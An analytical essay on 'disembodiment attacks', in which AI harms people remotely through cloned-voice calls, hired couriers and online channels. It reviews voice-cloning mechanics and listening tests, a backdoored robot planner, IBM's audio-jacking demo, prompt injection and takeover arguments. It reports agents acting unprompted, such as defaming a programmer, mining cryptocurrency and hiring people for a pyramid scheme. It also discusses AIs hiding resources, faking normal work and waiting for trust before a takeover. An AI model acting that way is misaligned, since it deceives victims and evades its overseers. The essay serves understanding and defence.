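# Disembodiment attacks: how AI systems can harm people through remote channels

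## What a disembodiment attack is

In a disembodiment attack, an AI system harms a person, or gets people to do harm, from a distance. It acts through phone calls, messages, online accounts, payments or hired helpers, with no robot or other machine at the scene. A phone scam in Florida in July 2025 followed the typical pattern. Sharon Brightwell, of Dover, answered a call and heard a crying voice, which she took to be her daughter's, say that she had caused a car accident. A man claiming to be a public defender then asked for $15,000 in bail. Brightwell withdrew the money and gave it to a "legal courier" who came to her house, according to FOX 13 News, in *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*. She believes the callers copied her daughter's voice, possibly from videos on social media. Detectives had not publicly confirmed that AI was involved.

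The term "disembodiment attack" is rare and has no settled definition. No research paper, law or technical standard appears to use it. A workable definition is harm to a person that an AI system causes entirely through remote channels, with no physical presence of its own. A remote channel is any way to reach a person without being physically present, such as a phone or video call, a text, an email, an online account, a payment, or another person acting on instructions. The courier on Brightwell's doorstep therefore does not exclude her case, because the courier was a person acting on orders and whoever gave them stayed away.

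### Three tests for membership

An event must meet three conditions to count as a disembodiment attack: the harm falls on a person or passes through a person's actions, every channel is remote, and the AI does a substantial part of the communicating or the deciding. Four examples show where the boundary lies.

| Example | Harm to or through a person | Every channel remote | Substantial part for the AI | Result |
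|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caller with a cloned voice demands bail money | Yes | Yes | Yes, the voice carries the deception | In |
| An AI agent hires a courier for a harmful errand | Yes | Yes, the courier is a person acting on instructions | Yes, it plans and gives the orders | In |
| An attacker hijacks a robot, which cuts someone | Yes | No, the robot is in the room | Yes | Out |
| Software breaks into a server and deals with no human | No | No route to a person at all | Yes | Out |

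The cloned-voice call comes closest to failing the requirement that AI do a substantial share of the work, because the AI's part can be very short. Amit Gupta of the security company Pindrop told AFP, in a report The Straits Times ran as *‘20 minutes of terror’*, that a distressed voice "may only need to sound believable for a few seconds". People can do the rest. In Brightwell's case, a man demanded the cash and a courier collected it. If the voice was synthetic, the call still qualifies, because the voice convinced Brightwell, who said nothing could have persuaded her that she was not hearing her daughter. A fraud in which AI only corrected the spelling of an email would not qualify. "Substantial" has no exact threshold, and a reasonable person could set it higher.

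The courier example depends on a newer kind of software called an AI agent. This is a language model (a program that produces text and can follow instructions) connected to tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal, such as sending mail or posting online. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and gives it the goal. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal paper on agents that hire people, Krook (2026) argues that an agent with a payment card and an account on a labour-hire platform gains "indirect (disembodied)" physical capabilities. Through the people it pays, it can drive cars, move objects and meet others face to face. It can also use their senses, for example by asking a courier whether the food smells bad. Krook imagines a bank robbery in which one hired person rents a van, another drives it to a given place and a third teaches the robber to pick locks.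 Some of them may not know about the robbery. The first test therefore has to count harm done through a person's actions, whether or not that person intends it.

The robot fails only one test, because the machine that does the damage is present. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, in Popular Science, describes a 2026 demonstration by computer scientists at Binghamton University in New York. They planted a hidden trigger in the language model that planned a robot's movements. When a request to cut an apple ended with the letters "CF", the model replaced the last step of the plan with cutting a hand, and the robot brought a plastic knife down on a plastic model hand. A language model did the planning, and with a real hand and a real knife the harm would fall on a person. But the robot's presence gives defenders a physical step to check, which a phone call lacks. The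 same team built a second system that reviews the robot's plan step by step before each action.

Criminologists already have a category for server break-ins. Maras (2026), in *AI crime*, calls them crimes "against the machine", meaning offences against the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, systems and networks. Krook cites an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that hacked a server during its training to mine cryptocurrency, although no prompt had asked for it. The agent did not have to deceive, persuade or pay anyone. The distinction is less clear when a break-in shuts down a hospital's computers and patients suffer, and a broader definition could include such cases. A break-in also becomes a disembodiment attack once the software starts to target people. Krebs on Security (2026) quoted a warning that an intruder with access to someone's AI agent could impersonate the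 owner to the owner's contacts and insert messages into existing conversations. If an AI writes those messages, the attack meets all three tests.

### The tool case, the automated case and the unprompted case

Disembodiment attacks differ in how much the AI controls. In the **tool case**, a person runs the attack and AI supplies one part, such as a voice. In the **automated case**, a person chooses the goal, and the AI writes to the target or speaks to them on the phone, adapting to their replies. In the **unprompted case**, the AI decides to act against a person without being told to.

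The Florida call looks like a tool case. The AI Incident Database lists it as *Incident 1217* and dates it to 9 July 2025. A machine-made classification in the database gives the cause as human and the intent as deliberate. Krook's example of the unprompted case is an agent that wrote and published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code.

Security researchers drew part of this distinction before language models were good enough to make it urgent. *Deepfake Social Engineering*, a 2021 conference paper by Canham, sorts attacks with synthetic media by who controls the false persona: a human "puppeteer", software, or both in turn. The mixed form was already in use in gift-card frauds, where a bot opened with a line such as "Are you available?" and a human took over after two or three exchanges. Canham attributed the handover to the bots' difficulty in staying believable,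 which limited their use. That difficulty has since lessened. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack methods involving AI maintained by the American research organisation MITRE, has an entry for language models that hold conversations with targets to extract private information, and describes them as "effective social engineers". In Canham's scheme, however, even a software-controlled persona works for a criminal, so the scheme does not cover software that picks a victim on its own.

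Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, summarises Hayward and Maas's 2021 division of crimes into those committed with AI, against AI and by AI. The tool case is clearly crime with AI. The unprompted case is closest to crime by AI, a class in which Campedelli includes a software agent that bought illegal goods online. *Deviant Machines* (2026), reviewing the same scheme, notes that crimes by AI raise problems of agency and attribution that the other two classes do not. The automated case falls between "with" and "by", because the software chooses the words used to cause harm that a person wants.

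Every agent has had some instruction from somebody, so deciding whether a case is unprompted takes some care. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has hired people to set up an illegal pyramid scheme, which the user never asked for. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for harm done by agents, offers a usable criterion, which is whether the harmful sequence "remains tethered to an authorized undertaking". One way an agent can fail to meet it is through what the paper calls "autonomous drift", in which the agent changes its own intermediate goals or starts using tools without checking with the user. By this criterion, the pyramid scheme is unprompted, and its targets are the people it defrauds.

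Prompt injection also makes attacks harder to classify. An outsider hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. This counts as an automated attack because a person chose the goal, even though the operator may think the agent went wrong by itself. Showing that an incident was unprompted therefore requires ruling out the operator and every outsider whose text the agent has read, which usually takes the agent's logs. Conversations in which a chatbot encourages a user towards violence or suicide are hard to classify for a different reason. They can pass all three tests, yet nobody set a harmful goal, and the encouragement alone is poor evidence that the software had one.

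Evidence for one of these cases does not establish the next. If the voice that Brightwell heard was synthetic, her loss shows that a short stretch of generated speech can deceive a mother. It does not show that software could have played the public defender, answered her questions and arranged the collection, because people did all of that. An experiment in which a model follows orders to deceive volunteers can supply evidence of what software can do when someone else provides the intention. It gives little evidence of whether the same model would act against a person unasked, which depends on its training and situation. The reverse inference is no safer. If an agent publishes a hostile blog post about a stranger unasked, that is weak evidence that it could talk anyone out of $15,000.

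Victims can seldom tell which case they met. A criminal can use software that alters the voice during a live call, a method MITRE lists in *Generate Content*, and may sound much the same to the person who answers as a fully synthetic caller. Hired helpers have the same difficulty. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of the hiring site RentAHuman, found that workers there have no practical way to tell whether their employer is a human or a program. Testimony can establish that an attack happened and what harm it did, but investigators need records from the operator, the platform or the developer to determine how much of it the AI did.

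### Voice cloning and the nearest established categories

Much of the public discussion concerns voice cloning, which uses a recording of a person to make synthetic speech that sounds like them. According to MITRE, a few seconds of recorded speech can be enough. Cloning is one technique within the category, and it lets an attacker impersonate a real person. An attack can also reach people remotely without impersonating anyone real, for example through a text message from an invented stranger, a payment to a courier or a defamatory post.

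A deepfake is synthetic audio, image or video that passes for a recording of a real person. Usage varies, and MITRE's *Generate Deepfakes* also covers synthetic text and people who never existed. The narrower sense is more useful for describing disembodiment attacks because it distinguishes stealing a real person's identity from inventing a false one.

The nearest established category is social engineering, which means getting people to give access, money or information by deceiving or pressing them. Phishing is social engineering by electronic means, usually email or text. Spearphishing is phishing aimed at a chosen person or organisation, and vishing, or "voice phishing", is social engineering by telephone or other voice call. Canham also uses the phrase "remote online social engineering", which covers much the same channels as disembodiment attacks. But social engineering in general needs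 no AI and can happen in person, as when an impostor talks their way past a receptionist. It is also limited to getting access, money or information through deception or pressure. The agent that attacked a programmer in public did not have to trick its target into anything, and a chatbot that encourages violence may gain no access, money or information.

Two entries in MITRE's *ATLAS* also come close. Under "Impersonation", an attacker poses as a trusted person or organisation to get the target to do something on the attacker's behalf. Unlike a disembodiment attack, this can be done without AI. A disembodiment attack doesn't require impersonation, because the agent can be open about being an AI. For example, Krook quotes a RentAHuman listing that asked for somebody to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David". That errand was harmless, but an agent could recruit someone for a harmful one just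 as openly.

"Deepfake-Assisted Phishing", which MITRE added in April 2026, is narrower still. It covers synthetic images, audio or video that lead targets to disclose passwords, transfer funds or grant access to systems. The Florida call fits it well, again if the voice was synthetic. The courier example does not, because nobody in it need see or hear a fake. MITRE labels the entry's maturity "Feasible", although its references include a reported fraud that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million, so the label is a poor guide to whether such attacks happen. A larger difference is that MITRE describes each of these techniques as something "adversaries" may do with AI, so the tool case and the automated case fit naturally in the catalogue, but an agent that acts against someone unprompted does not.

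The closest existing term comes from engineering. Dai, Xiang and Yang (2026), in *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents*, divide agents into embodied ones, which act through a physical machine such as a robotic arm or an unmanned vehicle, and "disembodied agents", such as chatbots, which complete their tasks in virtual spaces through digital signals alone. The term describes only how a system is built, and nearly all disembodied agents in this sense have no connection with an attack. They add that such agents can still affect the physical world through intermediaries. In a disembodiment attack, the intermediary may be the victim or a person the agent has hired.

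## The argument that an AI needs no body to harm people

A common reason for not worrying about AI is that a program has no body, so it cannot hold a weapon or walk through a door, and somebody can switch it off. Some people who do worry also see the danger in bodies. Butler argues in *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross* that humanity must not give them to AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls the lack of a body the "best possible counterargument" to the fear that a huge population of very capable AIs could take over the world. He replies in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

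Spelled out in full, the case has four premises:

1. Words, money and credentials are enough to set serious harm in motion. (Credentials are passwords, account access and anything else that proves who somebody is.)
2. An AI system with internet access can send messages, make payments and use credentials.
3. It can do these things well enough, and cheaply enough, for some attempts to succeed.
4. The people who could stop it will often fail to notice it or trace it in time.

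These premises concern what an AI can do. Whether it would do those things is a separate question, which Amodei considers the key one. That question hardly arises in the tool case or the automated case, because a person has already supplied the goal.

The same premises can support two different conclusions. The **modest claim** is that AI makes remote harm to individuals cheaper and more frequent. The **large claim** is that AI systems could disempower humanity, meaning that people would permanently lose control of their future. Most writers on the subject argue for the large claim, and the objections to it are often much weaker against the modest one.

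### Which premises are plain fact

Few people dispute that words, money and credentials can be used to cause harm. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could get help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking people. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AI far more capable than humans to kill everyone, compare this with crime bosses running their empires from prison. *Memetic Judo #2*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes a similar comparison with a dictator, who could not invade another country single-handed either.

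Both comparisons show that orders alone can do damage, but are weaker evidence about AI because an AI with a new email account starts without the advantages these people have. A crime boss in prison still has a gang, a reputation and associates outside who punish disobedience, and a dictator has an army that already obeys.

The premise about access is also mostly true. An internet connection lets an AI send messages, but its access to money and credentials depends on what its operator has connected, or on what it can earn, borrow or steal. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say that an AI with direct internet access can do anything a remote worker or a hacker could do from a computer. Such an AI does have the same channels, but whether a given AI has the skill to use them as well varies from task to task.

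The claims about success and detection need evidence, but the real events that Yudkowsky and Soares mention are mild. Language models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. Hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that did not exist, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to a language model that was not trying to draw a crowd. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that tended to flatter its users, so many of them demanded it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised. In each case people did something they were happy to do, so these events don't show that they would agree to a request like carrying a stranger's cash.

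Speed is one thing that can make an attack hard to stop. A fake bail call can be over in an afternoon, and an investigator who traces it a week later may catch the caller but not recover the money. A plan that runs for years gives banks, platforms and police many more chances to stop it.

### Electricity, money and a legal identity

AI runs on servers that people own, power and repair. The sceptic in *Memetic Judo #2* infers that an AI would probably not turn against humans while it depended on them for this. That is some reason to doubt that an AI would try to destroy everyone, but no reason to doubt that one would defraud a pensioner, because the power stations would keep running afterwards. A criminal who uses an AI for fraud also pays for its servers.

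Dependence matters more for an AI that acts alone, since anyone who notices can cut it off. In the 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, suggested that AIs could get around this by recruiting people to rent servers and buy property for them. The authorities would find such property hard to identify because, on paper, it would belong to a human. He also thought AIs might stay on a company's own machines while faking the signs of normal work.

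Computing costs limit these options, though perhaps not by much. Suppose a human-level AI needs 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the roughly 20 watts a human brain uses. That is far more than a home computer draws, and ordinary internet connections are generally too slow to spread one very large model across many machines. Hiding on hijacked home computers would therefore be difficult. But at a German electricity price of €0.33 per kilowatt-hour, the power would cost less than €7 an hour. Even with hardware costs added, an AI that could earn a skilled worker's wage might be able to pay for its own rented servers. A scam needs much less computing power, since smaller models that fit on one machine can hold a conversation.

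The AI would still have to get the money, and it has no bank account by default and no legal identity with which to open one. *Memetic Judo #2* lists several sources, including stolen accounts, copies of existing frauds, trading in volatile markets, and ordinary online work such as programming or customer service. Online work is the most convincing because it requires no crime or special insight. Trading is the least convincing, since the AI's competitors can use AI too. Many banks and employers also ask for proof of identity, so the AI would need its operator's documents, stolen ones, or a person willing to lend a name. This is a real obstacle for an AI without accomplices, though an agent whose operator has given it a payment card does not face it.

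### Helpers who refuse or report

An AI that works through people depends on them, and any helper may refuse, do the job badly or go to the police. *Memetic Judo #2* sorts possible helpers into people who do not know they are working for an AI, people who think it is on their side, victims of blackmail, and people who want to do harm anyway. Keeping helpers unaware that their employer is an AI does little to protect a plan, because a courier can find an errand suspicious whoever ordered it. The plan is safer when helpers do not know what the errand is for, as with some of the helpers in Krook's imagined bank robbery.

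A refusal is a small setback for the AI, because it can ask somebody else. A report is more dangerous to the plan, and the danger grows with the number of people involved. If each helper independently has a 5% chance of reporting the job to someone who acts on it, a plan with one helper avoids such a report 95% of the time. With 20 helpers the chance is 36%, and with 100 it is below 1%. The 5% is invented, and a report about one errand might not expose the others. Even so, the calculation shows why this objection is stronger against a conspiracy with many helpers than against a single collection of cash. Studies of hiring platforms can measure how often hired people refuse or report.

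### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

The economist Bryan Caplan has said that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is probably right, but there are many degrees of persuasion between selling somebody a car and causing a suicide with ten words. A scale proposed in 2026 divides this range into five levels, with arguments for and against an AI reaching each.

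| Level of persuasion | Reason to think an AI could reach it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than a friend or a good salesperson | AI already seems to do this | People know they are talking to a machine and can close the laptop |
| As good as an ordinary person who badly wants something | Humans manage it, and most of them hardly practise | Much persuasion is exchange, and an AI has no money, status or company to offer by default |
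| As good as history's most charismatic leaders | A few humans managed it, and many people already take advice from AI | Those leaders depended on their circumstances and on mass publicity |
| Stronger than any human, through tailored appeals to millions or through methods nobody understands | An AI could fit its message to each person and might find patterns that humans have missed | Advertisers already tailor messages, and hypnosis seems to work only on willing subjects |
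| Complete control, so that words or sounds trigger any action | Some state of the brain precedes every action | A conversation may carry too little information to model a brain or to steer it |

The top two levels are speculative, but the modest claim doesn't depend on them. Brightwell's callers asked for something a mother would willingly do if their story were true, so they only had to make her believe it. Most fraud takes place at the lower levels, which experiments can test.

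Impersonation also gets round the objection that people know they are talking to a machine. It works best when the contact is short, because a copy that does the same job as the original can still differ from it in many small ways, and people can check more of these the longer they examine it. A frightened person who hears a crying voice on the phone examines it for only a few seconds, while an AI posing as a colleague for two years would have to pass small checks the whole time.

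An AI with funds can offer people money in exchange for their help. Amodei writes that AIs could "manipulate (or simply pay)" large numbers of people to act for them in the physical world. Hiring someone for an ordinary job, such as delivering a parcel, doesn't take charisma. Payment works less well for an openly criminal job, because the AI has to offer enough to make up for the risk and the helper has to trust a stranger to pay.

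### If human criminals already do all this

People ran bail scams long before voice cloning, so an objector can fairly ask what AI adds. *Memetic Judo #2* replies that humans rarely pursue extreme goals, that few of them want everyone dead, and that no individual combines expert skill in so many fields with a computer's speed. That reply is about extinction, and someone defending only the modest claim that AI can harm people without a body can accept almost all of the objection, because the long record of human fraud is the best evidence that remote harm works. AI may still change how much such fraud costs to commit.

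An attempt at fraud is profitable, on average, when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost of trying. Suppose the gain is $15,000, the sum that Brightwell lost. If a skilled human caller costs $100 per attempt, the gang needs one success in 150 calls to break even. If software makes the call for $1, the gang needs only one in 15,000. These costs are illustrative, but in general, the cheaper each attempt is, the less persuasive it has to be to make a profit. An AI could be much less convincing than a human fraudster and still do more harm in total.

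The calculation leaves out the courier, the laundering of the money and the risk of arrest. If those are the main limits on a gang, cheaper conversation will change little, because the gang still cannot collect from many more victims. If the main limit is the supply of people who can talk convincingly on the phone all day, automation removes that limit. The main limit probably differs between types of crime. For example, a gang has to send someone to each victim if it collects cash at the door, but not if it takes the money by online transfer.

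### Why the large claim needs more

Karnofsky's argument is a useful test of the large claim because it does not require AI to be cleverer than people. He assumes that around 2036 there will be a system that can do anything a human can do remotely from a computer. He also assumes that training it takes about 10<sup>30</sup> computing operations and running one copy takes about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The computation used for training could run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or roughly 300 million years, so the developer could use its training hardware to run some 300 million copies for a year. By his comparison, several hundred million copies would be over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware, recruit human allies and eventually develop weapons. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine an enormous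 population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

He also asks them to assume that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and much of the argument depends on this assumption. Three hundred million skilled people with no common plan are closer to a labour market than to an army. To act together, the copies would need something like a shared, up-to-date picture of the world and a way to turn it into joint plans.

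*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky by a self-described non-specialist, raises more practical problems. An invention on paper has to go through prototypes, manufacturing, trials and regulators before it is worth much, and a manager who suddenly received a million new staff could not direct them. Rival states would compete for the technology, perhaps violently, and might put it to military use before commercial research. At 2021 prices, the training run alone would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. These objections mostly concern speed, and the reply still finds a takeover plausible. It accepts that AI can be dangerous without a body, and suggests that Karnofsky's conclusion does not depend on so many copies.

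Dependence on human labour is a central problem for an AI trying to take over the world, though it hardly matters to a fraudster. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 post predicting that advanced AI will defeat humanity by unremarkable means, says the hard part would be automating the economy, because AIs that killed everyone too soon would have nobody to do the manual work. One commenter replied that people could stay safe by keeping control of the robot factories, drones and virus laboratories that such a plan requires. This is a reasonable defence against a takeover, but it cannot stop a bail scam, in which the victim withdraws the money in person. Constantin, in *Rethinking AI*, accepts that the industry will sooner or later create minds as intelligent as ours but doubts that anything can master the physical world without interacting with it. That would hamper an AI trying to run mines and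 power stations, but it matters less to a scam caller, who mainly needs to understand people.

The two claims also differ in logical form. *Memetic Judo #2* defends its long list of methods by pointing out that they do not all have to be realistic. This is enough to show that an AI could do some harm, since ten independent methods, each with a 20% chance of working, give an 89% chance that at least one works. But the post also concludes that if a hostile AI of human-expert ability leaked onto the internet, and nobody contained it at once, humanity should assume it had lost for good. To win, the AI would need money, computing power, helpers, secrecy and eventually independence from human labour, all in the same plan. A plan with ten necessary steps, each with an independent 80% chance of working, succeeds only 11% of the time. An AI that could retry failed steps would have better odds, as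 long as its failures did not expose it.

It is therefore consistent to accept the modest claim and reject the large one. The security researcher Bruce Schneier takes a position in between. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he doubts that AI could cause human extinction but puts the risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei expects some destructive AI behaviour to threaten individuals first and perhaps, as models improve, humanity as a whole.

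Small harms may be a poor warning of large ones, however. Karnofsky returned to the subject in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025. He guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would involve coordination between AIs at different companies. He also suggested that the best strategy for an AI seeking a takeover might be to do nothing wrong and wait while people gave it more responsibility. An AI following that strategy would have strong reason to avoid fraud and blackmail, so a rise or fall in AI-run scams would be weak evidence of whether a takeover was coming.

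## How voice cloning works and what listening tests show

An AI must be good enough at particular tasks to harm people remotely, and imitating a voice is one of the few that researchers have measured repeatedly. Listeners used to recognise synthetic speech by its unnatural rhythm and robotic tone. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), recent systems have removed much of this difference from human speech, at least for untrained listeners.

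### From a short recording to a new sentence

A typical cloning system works in three stages. First, a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) converts a recording of the speaker into a list of numbers called an embedding, commonly about 200 to 1,000 numbers long. Developers train the network on recordings of many people until it produces similar lists for clips of the same person and dissimilar lists for clips of different people. The embedding therefore captures what stays the same from one sentence to the next, such as the timbre of the voice, and discards most of the words.

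Engineers usually compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used embeddings of 192 numbers to find the closest sound-alike for each of 220 speakers. The average similarity between speaker and sound-alike was 0.6. Software can also mix two voices in chosen proportions or produce a voice that belongs to nobody.

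In the second stage, a model uses a written text and the embedding to generate a compact description of the sound, such as a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment or a series of codes that each stand for a tiny slice of audio. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) lists families of speech generator, including one that produces the codes in order, much as a language model predicts the next word, and another that starts from random noise and reshapes it into speech. Some systems skip the separate embedding and treat the recording itself as an example to continue.

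The last stage, which engineers call a vocoder or decoder, turns the compact description into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play.

A few seconds of recording can be enough to clone a voice because the model has already learned from many other people how English speakers pronounce words, pause and stress a sentence. The recording only has to supply what is particular to one voice, though a short clip cannot contain all of that. If the clip comes from a cheerful video, the model has to infer from other people's speech how this person would sound when crying. The result may be wrong, but a parent who has rarely heard an adult daughter cry may have little to compare it with.

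### Changing a live speaker's voice

Voice conversion starts with speech instead of text. The software separates the speaker's words, timing and melody from the sound of their voice, then regenerates the speech in the target voice. A criminal can talk, hesitate and interrupt as usual while the listener hears somebody else. The criminal's choice of words, and often their accent and rhythm, come through as well. This is a tool case because a human holds the conversation.

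Delay matters on a live call because people usually begin to answer each other within about a fifth of a second. A two-second silence after a simple question can suggest a bad line, a reluctant speaker or a machine. Voice conversion software has to wait for a short stretch of speech before converting it. A longer stretch tends to improve the result by providing more context, but it also adds delay. A criminal can avoid this delay by playing a tearful plea recorded in advance, provided the victim doesn't expect the voice to answer questions.

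### How an automatic caller works

An automatic caller links three programs. Speech recognition turns the target's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech generator reads the reply aloud in the chosen voice. The cycle repeats until the call ends. No human has to listen or type, so the whole telephone call can be automated.

Each link adds delay. As an illustration, suppose the system waits 0.5 seconds to confirm that the other person has finished, then takes 0.3 seconds to recognise the words, 0.7 to write a reply and 0.4 to produce the speech. The total is 1.9 seconds, many times the normal gap between speakers. Developers can shorten the delay by having the system start speaking a reply before it has finished writing it. Errors also pass from link to link. If the recogniser gets a name wrong, the language model may reply about the wrong person. A plain transcript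 gives the model no sign that the target sounds suspicious or has started to cry.

### IBM's audio-jacking demonstration

In 2024 Chenta Lee, a security specialist at IBM, used the same components to alter a conversation between two real people. *Audio-jacking* describes how the software sat between the two speakers on a live call and transcribed what each of them said. A language model checked each sentence for a bank account number and let the original speech through if there was none. When it found one, the model substituted another number, and a speech generator spoke the altered sentence in a clone of the speaker's voice. The substitute account did not exist, and the demonstration had no victim.

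The language model followed the context of the conversation. If one speaker gave an account number and the other asked to hear "it" again, the model could identify what "it" referred to. The components ran on remote servers, which caused noticeable delays, so Lee had the cloned voice cover them by asking for a second to look up the number. This was a plausible excuse, since people often pause to do that.

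The demonstration belongs to the automated case, although humans did almost all the talking, because a person set the goal and software decided when to step in. It also shows that an attack can use the trust two people already have in each other. The main obstacle is getting access to the call, which better voice cloning doesn't solve. Lee suggests that an attacker could get access through malicious software on a phone or a compromised internet telephone service.

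The delay has since become much less of an obstacle. OpenAI's older voice mode for ChatGPT chained three models and took an average of 2.8 or 5.4 seconds to reply, depending on the language model. In May 2024 the company announced GPT-4o, a single model that takes in and produces sound directly, and gave its average response time as 0.32 seconds. Automating whole conversations has also become practical. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) mentions Daisy, an AI agent that the telecommunications company O2 released to waste phone scammers' time. Researchers have tested fully automated callers in controlled experiments.

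Listening tests give reason to doubt Lee's view that a fake voice used for a whole conversation would be relatively easy to detect, but they measure two different things. One is whether a clone sounds like the person it copies, which matters when a caller claims to be somebody the target knows. The other is whether it sounds human at all, which matters even if the caller claims to be a bank employee the target has never met.

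### Whether a clone sounds like the same person

Barrington, Cooper and Farid played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The clips in each pair contained different words, and the instructions did not mention AI. ElevenLabs' cloning service had copied each voice from the speaker's answers to two short prompts.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures. The real speech came from interviews and podcasts, and the clones came from another commercial system. The table shows how often listeners said the two voices belonged to the same person.

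| Pair of voices | Barrington and colleagues, median listener | Tang and Groh, average |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different speakers | 11% | 26% |

The second study's results look less favourable to cloning partly because its listeners had more trouble even with real speech. Its clips came from different interviews, and a person can sound quite different from one occasion to the next, whereas Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips for a single project. It is fairer to measure how much of the gap between "a different person" and "the same person" a clone closes. Clones closed 33 of the 43 percentage points in Tang and Groh's results, or 77%, and 81% of the gap in the earlier study. These figures are close, given the different speakers, cloning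 systems and ways of averaging.

These averages hide large differences between voices. Tang and Groh asked listeners to compare clones with the voices they were copied from. For 26% of these clones, most listeners thought they were hearing a different person, and for another 16%, listeners were evenly split. Each pair received only about ten judgements, so some of the variation is due to chance. Still, an attacker cannot assume that every voice can be copied well.

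Tang and Groh also compared listeners with 11 computer models that represent voices as numbers. When a model gave a clone a high similarity score, people said "same person" less often than they did for real recordings with similar scores. A clone can therefore get a high similarity score and still lack something that people hear in the real voice.

### Whether it sounds human

In their other test, Barrington and colleagues asked 300 different listeners whether single clips were real or AI-generated. Listeners correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy rose from 57% for scripted clips to 77% for unscripted ones, and to 83% for clips that combined both. The researchers suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and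 asking open questions. This advice is reasonable but provisional, because the unscripted clips also tended to be longer and listeners couldn't ask the voices questions.

Lavan and colleagues tested whether synthetic voices had become "hyperrealistic", meaning that people take them for human more often than real voices. They used 40 real speakers, 40 clones of those speakers and 40 generic AI voices that copied no one in particular. The 50 listeners who heard all three kinds judged 72% of the real voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices to be human. Listeners could hardly distinguish the clones from the originals, though the clones were not hyperrealistic.

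Psychologists measure this ability with a score called d′ ("d-prime"), which separates skill from a general tendency to answer "human":

d′ = *z*(share of real voices judged human) − *z*(share of synthetic voices judged human)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means listeners could not tell the voices apart. In a separate experiment with only clones and real voices, 50 listeners judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human. Those percentages give a d′ of about 0.10, matching the average that Lavan and colleagues reported, which did not differ reliably from zero.

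In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 listeners aged 18 to 30 on the same recordings of real and cloned voices, letting them play each clip only once. The listeners correctly identified 54% of the voices as real or cloned. Their confidence poorly predicted whether they were right.

Müller and Choong's study is the largest of this group, with 1,768 players of an online game and speech from 138 synthetic systems. Players did better, spotting 71% of the fakes, but that average includes some older kinds of generator. For commercial systems the figure was 61%, almost the same as in Barrington and colleagues' test. Participants chose to play, and the game revealed the answer after every clip, so they probably had more interest and practice than an ordinary person answering the phone. Müller also works at Resemble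 AI, a company that sells synthetic speech.

| Study | Listeners | Real voices judged real | Synthetic voices judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with generic voices added (clones shown) | 50 | 72% | 70% |
| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | 56% | 49% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 64% | 29% |

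The way the clips were prepared probably explains part of the gap between the first row and the next three. Lavan and colleagues made each clone from about four minutes of speech and regenerated any clip with an obvious fault. They also edited out background noise, breaths and hesitations from both the real and synthetic recordings, which removed some possible clues. A criminal preparing a short plea for help can also make several versions and keep the best. An automatic caller has to use whatever it generates, so results for carefully selected clips may overstate how human it would sound.

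Good clones also make people doubt real voices. Lavan and colleagues' listeners judged 81% of the real recordings to be human when the other voices were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the same recordings when the others were clones. Müller and Choong found a similar change over time. Players recognised 73% of real clips in a 2021 version of their game, compared with 64% in the new version, while their success with fakes barely changed. Müller and Choong interpret this as growing scepticism about all recorded speech, although the new game drew partly on newer collections of real speech, which may have been harder to judge.

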